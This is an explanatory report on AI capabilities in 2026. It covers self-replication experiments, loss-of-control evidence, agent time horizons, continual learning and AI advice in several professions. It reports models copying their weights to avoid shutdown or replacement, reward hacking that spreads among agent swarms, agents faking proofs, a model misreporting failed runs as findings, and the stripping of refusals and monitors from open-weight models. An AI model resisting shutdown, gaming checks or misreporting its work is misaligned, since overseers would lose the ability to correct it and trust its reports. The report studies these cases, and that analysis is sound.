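Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, replied that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and still did not show what its headline claimed. The researchers' software started the agents, the agents had orders to spread, and the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) lists similar objections from AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and from Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register*, a technology news site. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton business school professor, was more sympathetic and called the work a reminder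 to watch for thresholds in what models can do.

Kurtzer is right about the headline. GLM-5.2 was too big for the imitation devices, so it ran on a separate server and directed the copying from there. It installed a much smaller model, with 8 billion weights. The Fudan definition requires a copy to be able to do whatever the original does, so by that definition GLM-5.2 did not replicate. In von Neumann's terms, the constructor built something simpler than itself. Switching off GLM-5.2's server would have stopped the spread.

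The missing login is a weaker objection. Zhou and Freeman said that it made their result an upper bound on real-world success, and other researchers have shown that agents can break into weak machines. Cheap devices with poor security are also common, as the size of Kimwolf suggests. No single experiment has yet shown a model small enough for such devices breaking in, installing itself and continuing from there.

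The news since then has been mostly commentary. At the end of October, *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026) argued that the threat is less novel than it seems. As of early December, the forecast date is a few weeks away, and it is still unclear whether small models will meet it.

### A review of the evidence

Also in October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of abilities and tendencies that could let AI systems escape human control. The grades reflected whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole of the ability, and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. The paper rated the evidence on autonomous replication "Speculative". Only two of the studies dealt with it; one was weak evidence that AI systems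 can replicate on their own, and the other was weak evidence that they cannot.

The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the outcome. It is also out of date in one important way, because the review covers systems available up to the middle of 2025, and the models in the Palisade and Anthropic tests came later. Those tests, especially the chain across four rented computers, would strengthen the evidence that the ability exists, but their conditions were artificial, a weakness Uuk and colleagues found in nearly all the evidence they reviewed.

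More research may not fully remove that weakness. The most realistic test would be to release a self-copying model on the internet and see how far it got, but no responsible researcher would do that. Uuk and colleagues conclude that evidence on the most dangerous abilities may always fall short of what people would normally ask for. They also point out that studies with alarming results attract more attention than studies in which nothing happened, which creates a bias toward alarm.

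### Would a model try it without being told to?

In nearly all of these experiments, somebody told the model to copy itself or to spread, so the results measure ability rather than inclination. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score on RepliBench would not mean that a model would try to replicate of its own accord.

A few experiments have looked at whether AI systems are inclined to copy themselves. Pan and colleagues gave systems an unrelated task and let them discover that people intended to shut them down. In some cases the system first copied itself to another machine, although nobody had asked it to. Air and colleagues cite two more examples. Meinke and colleagues (2024) found that models sometimes tried to copy their weights to an outside server after learning they were about to be replaced. Zhang and colleagues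 (2025), a different team from the one that studied self-printing programs, gave models control of a group of computers and put them under pressure to keep a service running. More than half of the models tried to copy themselves.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* nevertheless said there was not yet evidence of models attempting to replicate spontaneously. The two findings are compatible if "spontaneously" means more than "without an explicit order". In the experiments, the researchers gave the model a reason to copy itself, such as a coming shutdown or an overloaded service, and access to the means of doing so. A model that copies itself then may be pursuing the task it was given, or imitating the many stories in which a threatened machine escapes. The experiments show that a model can copy itself without being told to if copying looks useful for something else, but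 they don't show how often such circumstances arise in ordinary use.

Some models also tend to refuse to copy themselves. GPT-5.4 refused more than half of Palisade's requests, and Qwen3.5-122B refused 62% of them. During RepliBench, some models skipped parts of a task that seemed unethical, or stopped after noticing that the environment was simulated. This makes ability harder to measure, because testers can't easily tell whether a model was unable to do a task or unwilling to try.

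Refusals give little protection when a model's weights are public. The institute reports that people can cheaply remove refusals from an open-weight model with basic techniques, and can switch off any separate program that monitors the model. Anyone who downloads such a model can then give it the goal of spreading, as the researchers did.

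## Can they work around the clock and keep learning?

If a working year is 2,000 hours, a machine that runs nonstop at human speed does about 4.4 worker-years of work in a year. At three times human speed, it does about 13, and 10,000 such copies do about 131,000.

The real figure is lower, because chips cost money, copies get in one another's way, and some of their work is wrong.

### Chips and money

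Ten thousand copies is not many for a large AI company. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Li and Bye (2026) estimated how many agents the world's newest AI hardware could run. They calculated how many AI chips could be made with the high-bandwidth memory projected to ship from 2025 through 2027, then multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They started with memory because a shortage of it limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make.

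Between 33 million and 167 million agents could run nonstop on the best models. Each would work 168 hours a week, so together they would put in as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees working 40 hours a week. Ten thousand copies would need at most about 0.03% of the hardware. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, could run as about 1.9 billion agents on the same chips. These figures don't account for the quality of the work, and some of the chips may sit unused until there are data centres to house them.

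The capacity to run agents also grew 4.6 times in one year, while computing power grew 2.6 times (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). Capacity doubles about every five and a half months and computing power about every nine. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) explains that the two rates differ because Li's index of capacity also counts memory and the links between chips. Memory and these links matter a great deal to an agent that has to keep a long record of its work at hand.

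Demand may grow faster still. Epoch AI warned that if current trends continued, a shortage was likely, especially for the long-running work that agents do, and would raise the price of the best models. So the hardware discount depends mostly on money. If a copy costs $5 an hour to run, an illustrative figure, 10,000 copies cost $438 million a year, or about $3,300 per worker-year.

### Sharing the work

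Some steps in a project can't be split among copies, such as waiting for an experiment to finish. If such steps take up 5% of the time a single copy would need, N copies need 0.05 + 0.95/N of that time. With 10,000 copies the project goes about 20 times as fast, and adding another 10,000 makes almost no difference.

Coordination takes time too. In January 2026 the software company Cursor reported that when it put twenty agents of equal rank to work on the same code, they got through about as much as two or three should have, because they spent most of their time waiting for one another to release files. Cursor got better results after it made some agents planners, which assigned tasks to the rest. In one project, hundreds of agents at a time worked for almost a week and produced more than a million lines of code for a web browser. A second project, which converted Cursor's own code from one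 programming framework to another, took more than three weeks.

The next month Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported a two-week run in which 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. The compiler was 100,000 lines long, cost just under $20,000 and could build Linux, a widely used operating system. When the copies started on Linux, they all ran into the same bug, and each fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so for a while the 16 copies got no more done than one would have. Carlini fixed this by letting an established compiler handle most of the files, so that each copy had different bugs to work on.

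These are among the longest documented agent runs of 2026, but each was made up of many shorter sessions. Carlini's run had nearly 2,000, each starting from the files and notes that earlier ones had left. Cursor also had to restart its agents regularly because they drifted away from the goal. In February, OpenAI reported that a single agent using its coding model had worked without a break for about 25 hours and written a design program of about 30,000 lines.

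### How long a task can they finish?

An agent can run for a week and do only small jobs, so how long it runs is a poor guide to its ability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the time a human expert would need for a task that the agent is predicted to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. The agent may take much more or less time than the expert.

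In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours, more than three working days, and its doubling time at about 3.6 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. At that pace, the horizon would reach 168 hours in nine or ten months and a full working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years. An update from METR (2026) in January had put the doubling time at about 196 days over the whole history of the measurements. The update used 228 tasks, of which only 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and the latest models could already do most of them.

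The growth rate is more certain than the horizon itself. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times, since some tasks had only a few human attempts and others had no successful ones. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%. But if the human times were wrong by as much as people differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anything from 12 to 62 hours.

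Multiplying task length by the same factor doesn't always add the same difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. The early part of the trend therefore looks more impressive than it was. The recent part is affected little, because beyond 30 minutes difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length.

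### Why long tasks fail

The philosopher Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a very simple model of METR's results. An agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human working time, just as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The time horizon is then a half-life. If the horizon is h hours, the chance of completing a task of t hours is

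S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

With a 27-hour horizon, an agent completes an 8-hour task about 81% of the time and a 168-hour task about 1% of the time.

Ord has since changed his mind. Hamilton (2026) tried a formula with one more number in it, which can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k).

This is Ord's original model when k is 1, but when k is below 1, the risk of failure falls as the task goes on. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* reports that k was significantly below 1 for every model. The values clustered around 0.6 and changed little over the years, while the value for people was about 0.37. One possible reason the risk falls is that agents that misunderstand a task tend to fail early, so most of those still working after several hours have understood it.

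The table applies these values to a 27-hour horizon. The last column describes a person who also completes 27-hour tasks half the time.

| Length of task | Constant risk (k = 1) | AI agent (k = 0.6) | Person (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 97% | 91% | 81% |
| 8 hours | 81% | 72% | 64% |
| 27 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 168 hours | 1% | 13% | 26% |

So the newer model predicts a higher success rate on very long tasks and a lower one on short tasks. Under the constant-risk model, this agent would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to 23 minutes. With k at 0.6, that falls to less than a minute and a half. Hamilton also found that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the new formula, and it gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody really knows how long a task agents can do with 99% reliability, although a lot of useful work requires it.

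All of these formulas treat a task as a single attempt that either succeeds or fails. Outside checks can greatly improve the odds. Suppose the 168-hour task is divided into 21 pieces of eight hours, and a perfect test catches every failure at the end of a piece. Under the constant-risk model, each attempt at a piece succeeds 81% of the time. If the agent gets up to three attempts at each piece, it completes all 21 about 87% of the time, compared with 1% for the whole task in a single attempt. Even with unlimited retries, the work takes only about 23% longer on average than it would if no attempt failed.

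The test has to be reliable, though. If it misses one bad piece in ten, the chance that all 21 accepted pieces are sound is about 62%, however often the agent retries. There also has to be a test to run. A programmer can test whether code runs, but nobody can check after eight hours whether a research project is heading in a useful direction.

### Work that is hard to mark

METR has begun to test this kind of work too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its own staff could use, and the staff judged none of them good enough. The models are improving, though. Claude Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar", while every model from a year earlier was "clearly below" it. There are too few such tasks to measure the rate of progress reliably.

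The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's horizons are badly misleading about ordinary work. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on how well their models do tasks set by their own employees. Faisal reports the resulting horizons, at 80% reliability, as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long.

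Part of this gap comes from the long estimates Naam used, which were extrapolated from a general index of AI ability rather than measured directly by METR. Employees may also hand over vague or impossible tasks that no model could complete. But it is hard to explain a gap of more than thirtyfold entirely this way, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' real tasks than on METR's original ones.

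Nobody has measured all these discounts for a team of 10,000. If the copies are busy for 80% of the hours, spend half of that time checking, coordinating and redoing work, and get a fifth of the rest wrong, about 42,000 of the original 131,000 worker-years remain. Even if nine-tenths of the effort were wasted, 13,000 would remain. Large numbers therefore make up for a lot of waste on work the copies can do, but they help much less with a task that every copy gets wrong.

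### Identical copies make the same mistakes

Retrying works best when failures are independent. Suppose a model answers one kind of question wrongly 10% of the time. If five copies vote and their errors are unrelated, the majority is wrong less than 1% of the time. If they all err on the same questions, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the unanimous vote makes the wrong answer look more reliable.

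Copies of one model are partly independent. They have the same weights and so the same habits and gaps in knowledge, but they may be working from different notes, and a model usually chooses its words partly at random. By a standard statistical formula, if the correlation between any two of n opinions is r, together they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a thousand copies are worth about five independent advisers. Using models from several companies helps, as long as the companies didn't train them on much the same material.

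Agents can also pick up faults from one another. One such fault is reward hacking, which means getting a good score by cheating the test instead of doing the task. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Sumer Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, and they kept cheating on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

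The most worrying result is that rejecting the teammate's cheat gave little protection. A checker that catches cheats is therefore not enough if other agents can still see them. Vaid's agents picked up the habit just from seeing an example, with no change to their weights.

### Why new training can erase old skills

An agent loses that kind of learning when it starts again without the example. Lasting improvement is harder because of how neural networks store knowledge.

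A tiny model might have two weights, w₁ and w₂, both equal to 1. It multiplies each of two inputs by its weight and adds the results. For the inputs (1, 1) it gives 2, which is correct. A trainer then wants it to give 3 for the inputs (1, 0). The second input is zero, so w₂ has no effect on the answer, and training changes only w₁, from 1 to 3. The model has learned the new task, but it now gives 4 instead of 2 for (1, 1).

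Weights of 3 and −1 would get both answers right. Training on the new example alone never produces them, because nothing in that example penalises damage to the old skill. The same thing happens in a large model, where every weight contributes to many skills. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then to add two. Within a few rounds of learning to add two, it lost almost everything it had learned about adding one. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

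The oldest remedy is replay, which mixes old examples with the new ones. It works in the tiny model, because training on both examples leads to 3 and −1. For a large model, replay means keeping a lot of old material and paying to train on it again. Another remedy, from 2017, estimates how much each weight matters to the old skills and penalises changes to the important ones.

### Where an agent can keep a lesson

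Today's agents mostly avoid the problem by not changing their weights. The simplest place to store what they learn is the context, which is all the text the model can read while it works. A model can learn a lot this way, such as the layout of an unfamiliar program, but it loses what it learned when the session ends. The context also has limited space. An agent that produces 50 tokens a second would fill a context of a million tokens in about five and a half hours, so if it worked around the clock it would have to summarise and discard older text several times a day.

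Written memory lasts longer. The agent saves notes to a file for later sessions to read, as Carlini's did. Notes also helped the small self-copying models in Zhou and Freeman's experiments. When there are too many notes to read, the agent needs retrieval, a search that brings only the relevant passages into the context. Retrieval fails if nothing prompts the agent to search, whereas a person who has been burned by a stove is careful around the next one without having to look anything up.

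A weight update stores the lesson in the model itself, so it takes up no room in the context. It can also improve a skill that is hard to describe in words. But it takes more computation, can erase other skills, and is hard to inspect afterwards.

### Recent methods

Researchers have made progress with both notes and weights. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), by a team from Stanford University, the AI company SambaNova and the University of California, Berkeley, gives an agent a growing playbook of strategies, which it updates by adding and correcting individual entries instead of rewriting the whole playbook. This improved results on agent tasks by 10.6% over strong alternatives, with no change to the weights. The paper also shows why rewriting is risky. In one test, a model that kept rewriting its own notes had an accuracy of 66.7% when they were 18,282 tokens long. The next rewrite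 cut them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, lower than with no notes.

One approach to updating weights is to change fewer of them. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Jessy Lin and colleagues added a large bank of memory slots to a model and updated only the slots that the model used far more for a new fact than for ordinary text. They then retested the model on questions it had handled before. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary training on new facts, by 71% with a popular method that trains a small add-on to the weights, and by 11% with the memory slots. The model learned just as much new information with the memory slots as with the other methods.

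Another approach is to let the model write its own study material. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), trained a model to restate a passage in the form it would learn the most from. The model then trained on these notes and answered questions about the passage without seeing it. Training on the passage alone raised accuracy only from 32.7% to 33.5%, but training on the model's own notes raised it to 47%. However, the model still gradually forgot earlier passages as it learned new ones.

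In January 2026 another MIT group addressed forgetting more directly in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*. A model does better with a worked example in its context, so the version with the example can teach the version without it. Because the teacher's answers stay close to what the model would have written anyway, training disturbs less of what the model has already learned. On science questions the method reached about 70%, versus 66% for ordinary training on the examples, and a single model learned three skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones.

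These results are promising, but the models were small and learned a handful of skills or a few thousand facts. None of the experiments came close to the conditions of a year of learning on the job, when a machine would have to absorb new material every day, much of it wrong or contradictory, without anyone to select it.

### Passing one copy's lesson to all of them

If continual learning did work, copies would gain more from it than people do. Suppose each of 10,000 copies learns one useful thing a month. If they can pool their lessons, each copy gets more than 300 new ones a day. A written lesson takes a moment to send, and a weight update is a file that can be copied. Developers could also keep the previous version and restore it if the update turned out badly, which is impossible with a human apprentice.

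Updates from different copies are hard to combine. If two copies learn different things and change the same weights in opposite directions, averaging their changes can erase what both learned. Training one model on all the copies' experiences is safer, but it is slower and brings back the risk of forgetting.

False lessons also spread as fast as true ones. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents that worked on mathematical proofs and shared a library of accepted ones. One agent learned to redefine the symbols in a problem, which made an unproved conjecture trivially true without changing its text. It recorded this in its memory as a breakthrough. The system automatically added accepted proofs to the library, so other agents looking there for good techniques found the fraudulent ones.

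The agents had solved 37 problems honestly by then. They used fake proofs to "solve" the remaining 34 in 27 minutes, according to the technology site tbreak. About 24% of the agents objected by checking the fake proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the fraud. The library needed a second test, independent of the original checker, for each agent's discovery before the other agents could use it.

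Such a stage would matter even more if the model's weights changed. People can read a bad entry in a library and delete it, but they can't easily find a bad habit among hundreds of billions of numbers. A model that keeps changing may also stop behaving like the version its developers tested for safety.

### Is the lack of continual learning a serious obstacle?

A June 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, made the best-known case that AI's inability to learn on the job is a serious obstacle. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what a general learning machine would have.) Patel argued that people are valuable at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, study their own failures and make small improvements. He compared today's models to a saxophone student who plays one note and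 is then sent home. The teacher writes down what went wrong, and the next student reads the instructions and tries to play straight away. Patel argued that no instructions would be good enough. He guessed that by about 2032 AI would learn on the job as easily as people do.

Good's schoolmate who could not explain his breast-stroke had the same difficulty. How serious it is depends largely on how much of a job people can write down. The poor results on employees' tasks at OpenAI and Google may support Patel, because such tasks often depend on unwritten knowledge that everybody in the office shares. A new employee would also do badly at them at first, but would improve within a few months.

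Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took the other side in a February 2026 interview with Patel. He thought the broad knowledge a model gains from training, together with what it can learn within its context, may be enough for most of what people hope for from AI. A context of a million tokens holds more than a person could read in several days, so a model can take in a great deal about a new job before it starts. He also thought there was a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two.

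The record since then favours Amodei on work with clear tests. Horizons have kept growing about tenfold a year, and models have proved famous theorems without changing their weights as they worked. Companies also release new models every few months, so AI systems do learn from experience, but in batches and through their developers. A batch can include general lessons about programming or law, but is less likely to include how a particular hospital runs its wards, because the hospital may not share its records and the lesson would be of little use to anyone else.

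So continual learning seems unnecessary for a machine that proves theorems or writes software, but much more important for one that has to replace an experienced colleague. Patel's argument also implies that continual learning could bring abrupt change. He suggested that copies that could learn on the job throughout the economy and pool their lessons might soon amount to a superintelligence, even if nobody improved the underlying methods.

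## Can one machine give expert advice in every profession?

The best models now answer exam questions and write short professional documents about as well as experts do, across dozens of occupations. They do much worse on complete paid projects, and researchers know little about whether the models' advice leaves clients better off. Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. For example, a law graduate who has passed the US bar exam may not yet draft contracts that a senior lawyer would accept. Someone who drafts good contracts may still manage a whole case badly, and a client who gets excellent advice may still lose.

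### Examinations

OpenAI reported in 2023 that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam. Models now score so high on tests of this kind that the tests can measure little further improvement. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 96.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

An exam question contains the facts needed to answer it and has an agreed right answer. Professionals have to find the facts themselves, often in badly organised documents. Surge AI, which sells data for training and testing models, built a test from 100 tasks of this sort, such as reviewing an insurance claim for hail damage. Doctors, lawyers, bankers and other professionals wrote and graded them. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that came out before Astra, scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond but 30.7% on this test.

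### Documents that an expert would accept

The broadest test of professional documents is OpenAI's GDPval, which has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine largest sectors of the US economy and picked the occupations in each whose workers together earn the most and work mostly on a computer. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager has to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and in another, a private investigator has to write a report on an insurance claim. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

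Other experts in the same occupation grade the results by comparing a model's document with a human professional's, without knowing which is which. They grade a sample of 220 tasks, and each comparison takes more than an hour. The score is the share of comparisons in which the model's document wins or ties.

In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6% on GDPval. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9% by April 2026. OpenAI left GDPval out of the results it published for GPT-6 Astra. A score of 84.9% means that experts preferred the human's document in only about 15% of comparisons, not that the model is right 85% of the time. Two experts agree with each other only 71% of the time.

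The test leaves out much of what makes professional work difficult. Patwardhan and colleagues put all the necessary context into the request, and found that models did worse with less context. They also excluded tasks that depend on talking to other people, on confidential records, or on knowledge nobody has written down.

GDPval also leaves out most professions. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) adds 83 tasks from 36 more occupations, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers, which brings the number of occupations covered to 80. US government statistics list more than 800 occupations, and many of them are mostly physical work.

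A model that leads overall is not equally good at everything, either. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks in fields where they expect AI to matter most, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite being bad at software engineering.

### Whole paid projects

Freelancers have to deliver finished work that a client will pay for. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built, consists of 240 real projects that freelancers had completed on Upwork, an online marketplace. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects represent more than 6,000 hours of work, worth over $140,000. Human evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good.

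*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported a best score of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* (Center for AI Safety). Stronger models have come out since, so the best score today is probably higher.

GPT-5.5 won or tied on 84.9% of GDPval comparisons but succeeded on only 6.3% of these projects, partly because the kind of work differs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the evaluators need to be able to see or hear the result, so the projects lean towards animation, product design and architecture, which models are weaker at than writing. The projects are also longer, at 29 hours on average, but the models' success rate did not fall on longer projects, so the time horizons that METR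 measures on software tasks are a poor guide here.

One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crude. Another client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was untextured and misshapen. An evaluator who looked only at the picture would have missed these flaws. The Center for AI Safety also used an AI agent as the judge, and the agent passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did.

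A low success rate can also eliminate the savings. The Center let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount every time, its 15.8% success rate would bring the cost of each acceptable project to about $950 ($150 ÷ 0.158), while the average client had paid a freelancer roughly $600. The true figure is lower because most projects finished under budget, but someone would also have to identify the acceptable deliverables.

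Few of these projects involve giving advice, but a test by Epoch AI comes closer. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks drawn from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The staff marked the results by the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

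Epoch counted work that met 13 of its 20 requirements as a failure, because it would still have to go back for revision. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about those models' abilities, which would have misled a manager who trusted the report.

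*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models Epoch tested in November met the standard it sets for employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general ability. The test had eleven tasks from one small organisation, so its results are weak evidence about other employers. It also leaves out a success, because Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

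Wharton professor Ethan Mollick reached a similar view after using Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026), he calls it "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He adds that most jobs also involve a lot of other work.

### Medicine

Models do fairly well on written medical questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.4% on HealthBench Professional, a test marked by another AI model, and its rivals scored slightly lower. But scores on written answers don't measure whether patients get better. To find that out, researchers need to compare patients who got AI-assisted care with similar patients who did not.

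The best such comparison is a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women who came for breast-cancer screening. Normally two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, software rated each scan's risk and marked suspicious areas, and most low-risk scans then went to only one radiologist. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports that screening caught 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, without more false alarms. Interim results had shown that the software cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

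The percentages count both the cancers found by screening and those doctors diagnosed before the woman's next screening. The later diagnoses matter most because they include the cancers that screening missed. They were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could be due to chance. Together, the figures imply that screening with AI found about 29% more cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been growing too slowly to cause harm. Only longer follow-up can show whether fewer women die.

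The trial is strong evidence that AI can improve medical work, but it does little to show that one machine could give expert advice in every profession. The software only reads mammograms, and a radiologist made the final decision.

### Law

No comparable trial has followed legal clients to see how their cases turned out. The closest evidence comes from *APEX-Agents* (2026), which has 33 simulated projects in law, consulting and investment banking, with an average of 166 files each, many of them irrelevant. Experts first acted out the projects, sending emails and writing reports, so that the files would resemble those of a real office.

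A tax case in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) shows how a correct answer can still be bad advice. Anna, a client, had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An American who has lived in a home for at least two of the five years before selling it can usually keep up to $250,000 of the profit free of tax. The AI agent correctly told her she would qualify on either date, but it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying at the end of August 2027. If the sale fell through and she waited for a better market, she could face a large tax bill. Anna hadn't asked about a deadline because she didn't know there was one, and a good accountant would have brought it up.

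Even so, many people would have nobody else to ask. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated in *The Justice Gap* (2022) that low-income Americans get too little legal help, or none, for 92% of their serious civil legal problems. An adviser that misses some deadlines may be much better for them than no adviser. The benefit is smaller in a dispute if both sides use the same machine, since they can't both win.

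### Teaching

Three randomised trials of AI tutors in 2026 each had a different result. In one, teachers in Sierra Leone used Google's Gemini tutor with their classes for eight weeks. Google DeepMind (2026) reports in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* that maths scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, more than pupils there typically gain in a year. That gain moves an average pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The stronger pupils gained most.

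*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. Pupils who also had its AI tutor made small gains, similar to those of pupils who used the website without the tutor. The pupils seldom used the tutor, so the trial gives little evidence of how good it was.

An AI tutor seems to have done harm at an American university. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu et al., 2026) compared sections of the same courses across 30 instructors. Access to the tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move an average student down to about the 36th percentile.

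The tutors, subjects and students' ages all differed, so nobody can say for certain why the results did. One plausible reason is that the teachers in Sierra Leone decided when and how their pupils used the tutor. Students left to themselves can ignore a tutor, as most did in Tennessee, or let it do the thinking they needed to practise, which is why a good hint can help them more than a perfect answer.

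### Why good answers may not lead to good outcomes

Advice helps only if the adviser has the right facts and gives a sound answer, and the client then acts on it. If the chances of these three steps are, say, 80%, 95% and 70%, the advice works about 53% of the time. A machine that never gave an unsound answer would raise this only to 56%. Getting 90% of clients to act on the advice would instead raise it to 68%. Developers have worked mainly on the soundness of the answers, which in many fields may no longer be the weakest step.

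The missing facts are often local. A model may have information on the standard treatment for an infection but not on whether the nearest pharmacy has run out of the drug. A human adviser who lives in the same town or has known the client for years picks up many such facts without being told.

Clients also leave out information that an adviser needs. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what was wrong and what they should do. Language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used a search engine or any other method they chose. Some left out important symptoms, and others didn't use a correct suggestion from the model.

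Those models date from 2024, and newer ones are better at finding out what they need to know. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that that model's successor solves extremely hard problems but often can't work out what the user wants.

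Another difficulty is that people judge an adviser partly by how sure and polished they sound, and a model can sound both when it is wrong, as with GPT-5.5's bathroom and GPT-6 Astra's experiment. In 2023 a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting a legal brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have checked the citations in minutes, but a client without legal training might not have known how.

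That judge held the lawyers responsible, but it is often unclear who should pay for bad advice from a machine. A patient can sue a negligent doctor, who usually has insurance. When a chatbot gives the advice, the blame might lie with its developer, the business that offers it, or the user who ignored a warning to consult a professional. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate Jake Moffatt, who had relied on wrong information about bereavement fares from the chatbot on the airline's website. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

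European Union member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a directive that treats software as a product, so its maker can be liable if a defect causes injury, damages property or destroys data. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as Anna's possible tax bill.

As long as liability is unsettled, many organisations will want a qualified person to approve whatever the machine recommends. This protects clients but removes much of the advantage of having thousands of copies. A doctor who takes five minutes to check each recommendation can approve at most 96 in an eight-hour day, however many copies produce them.

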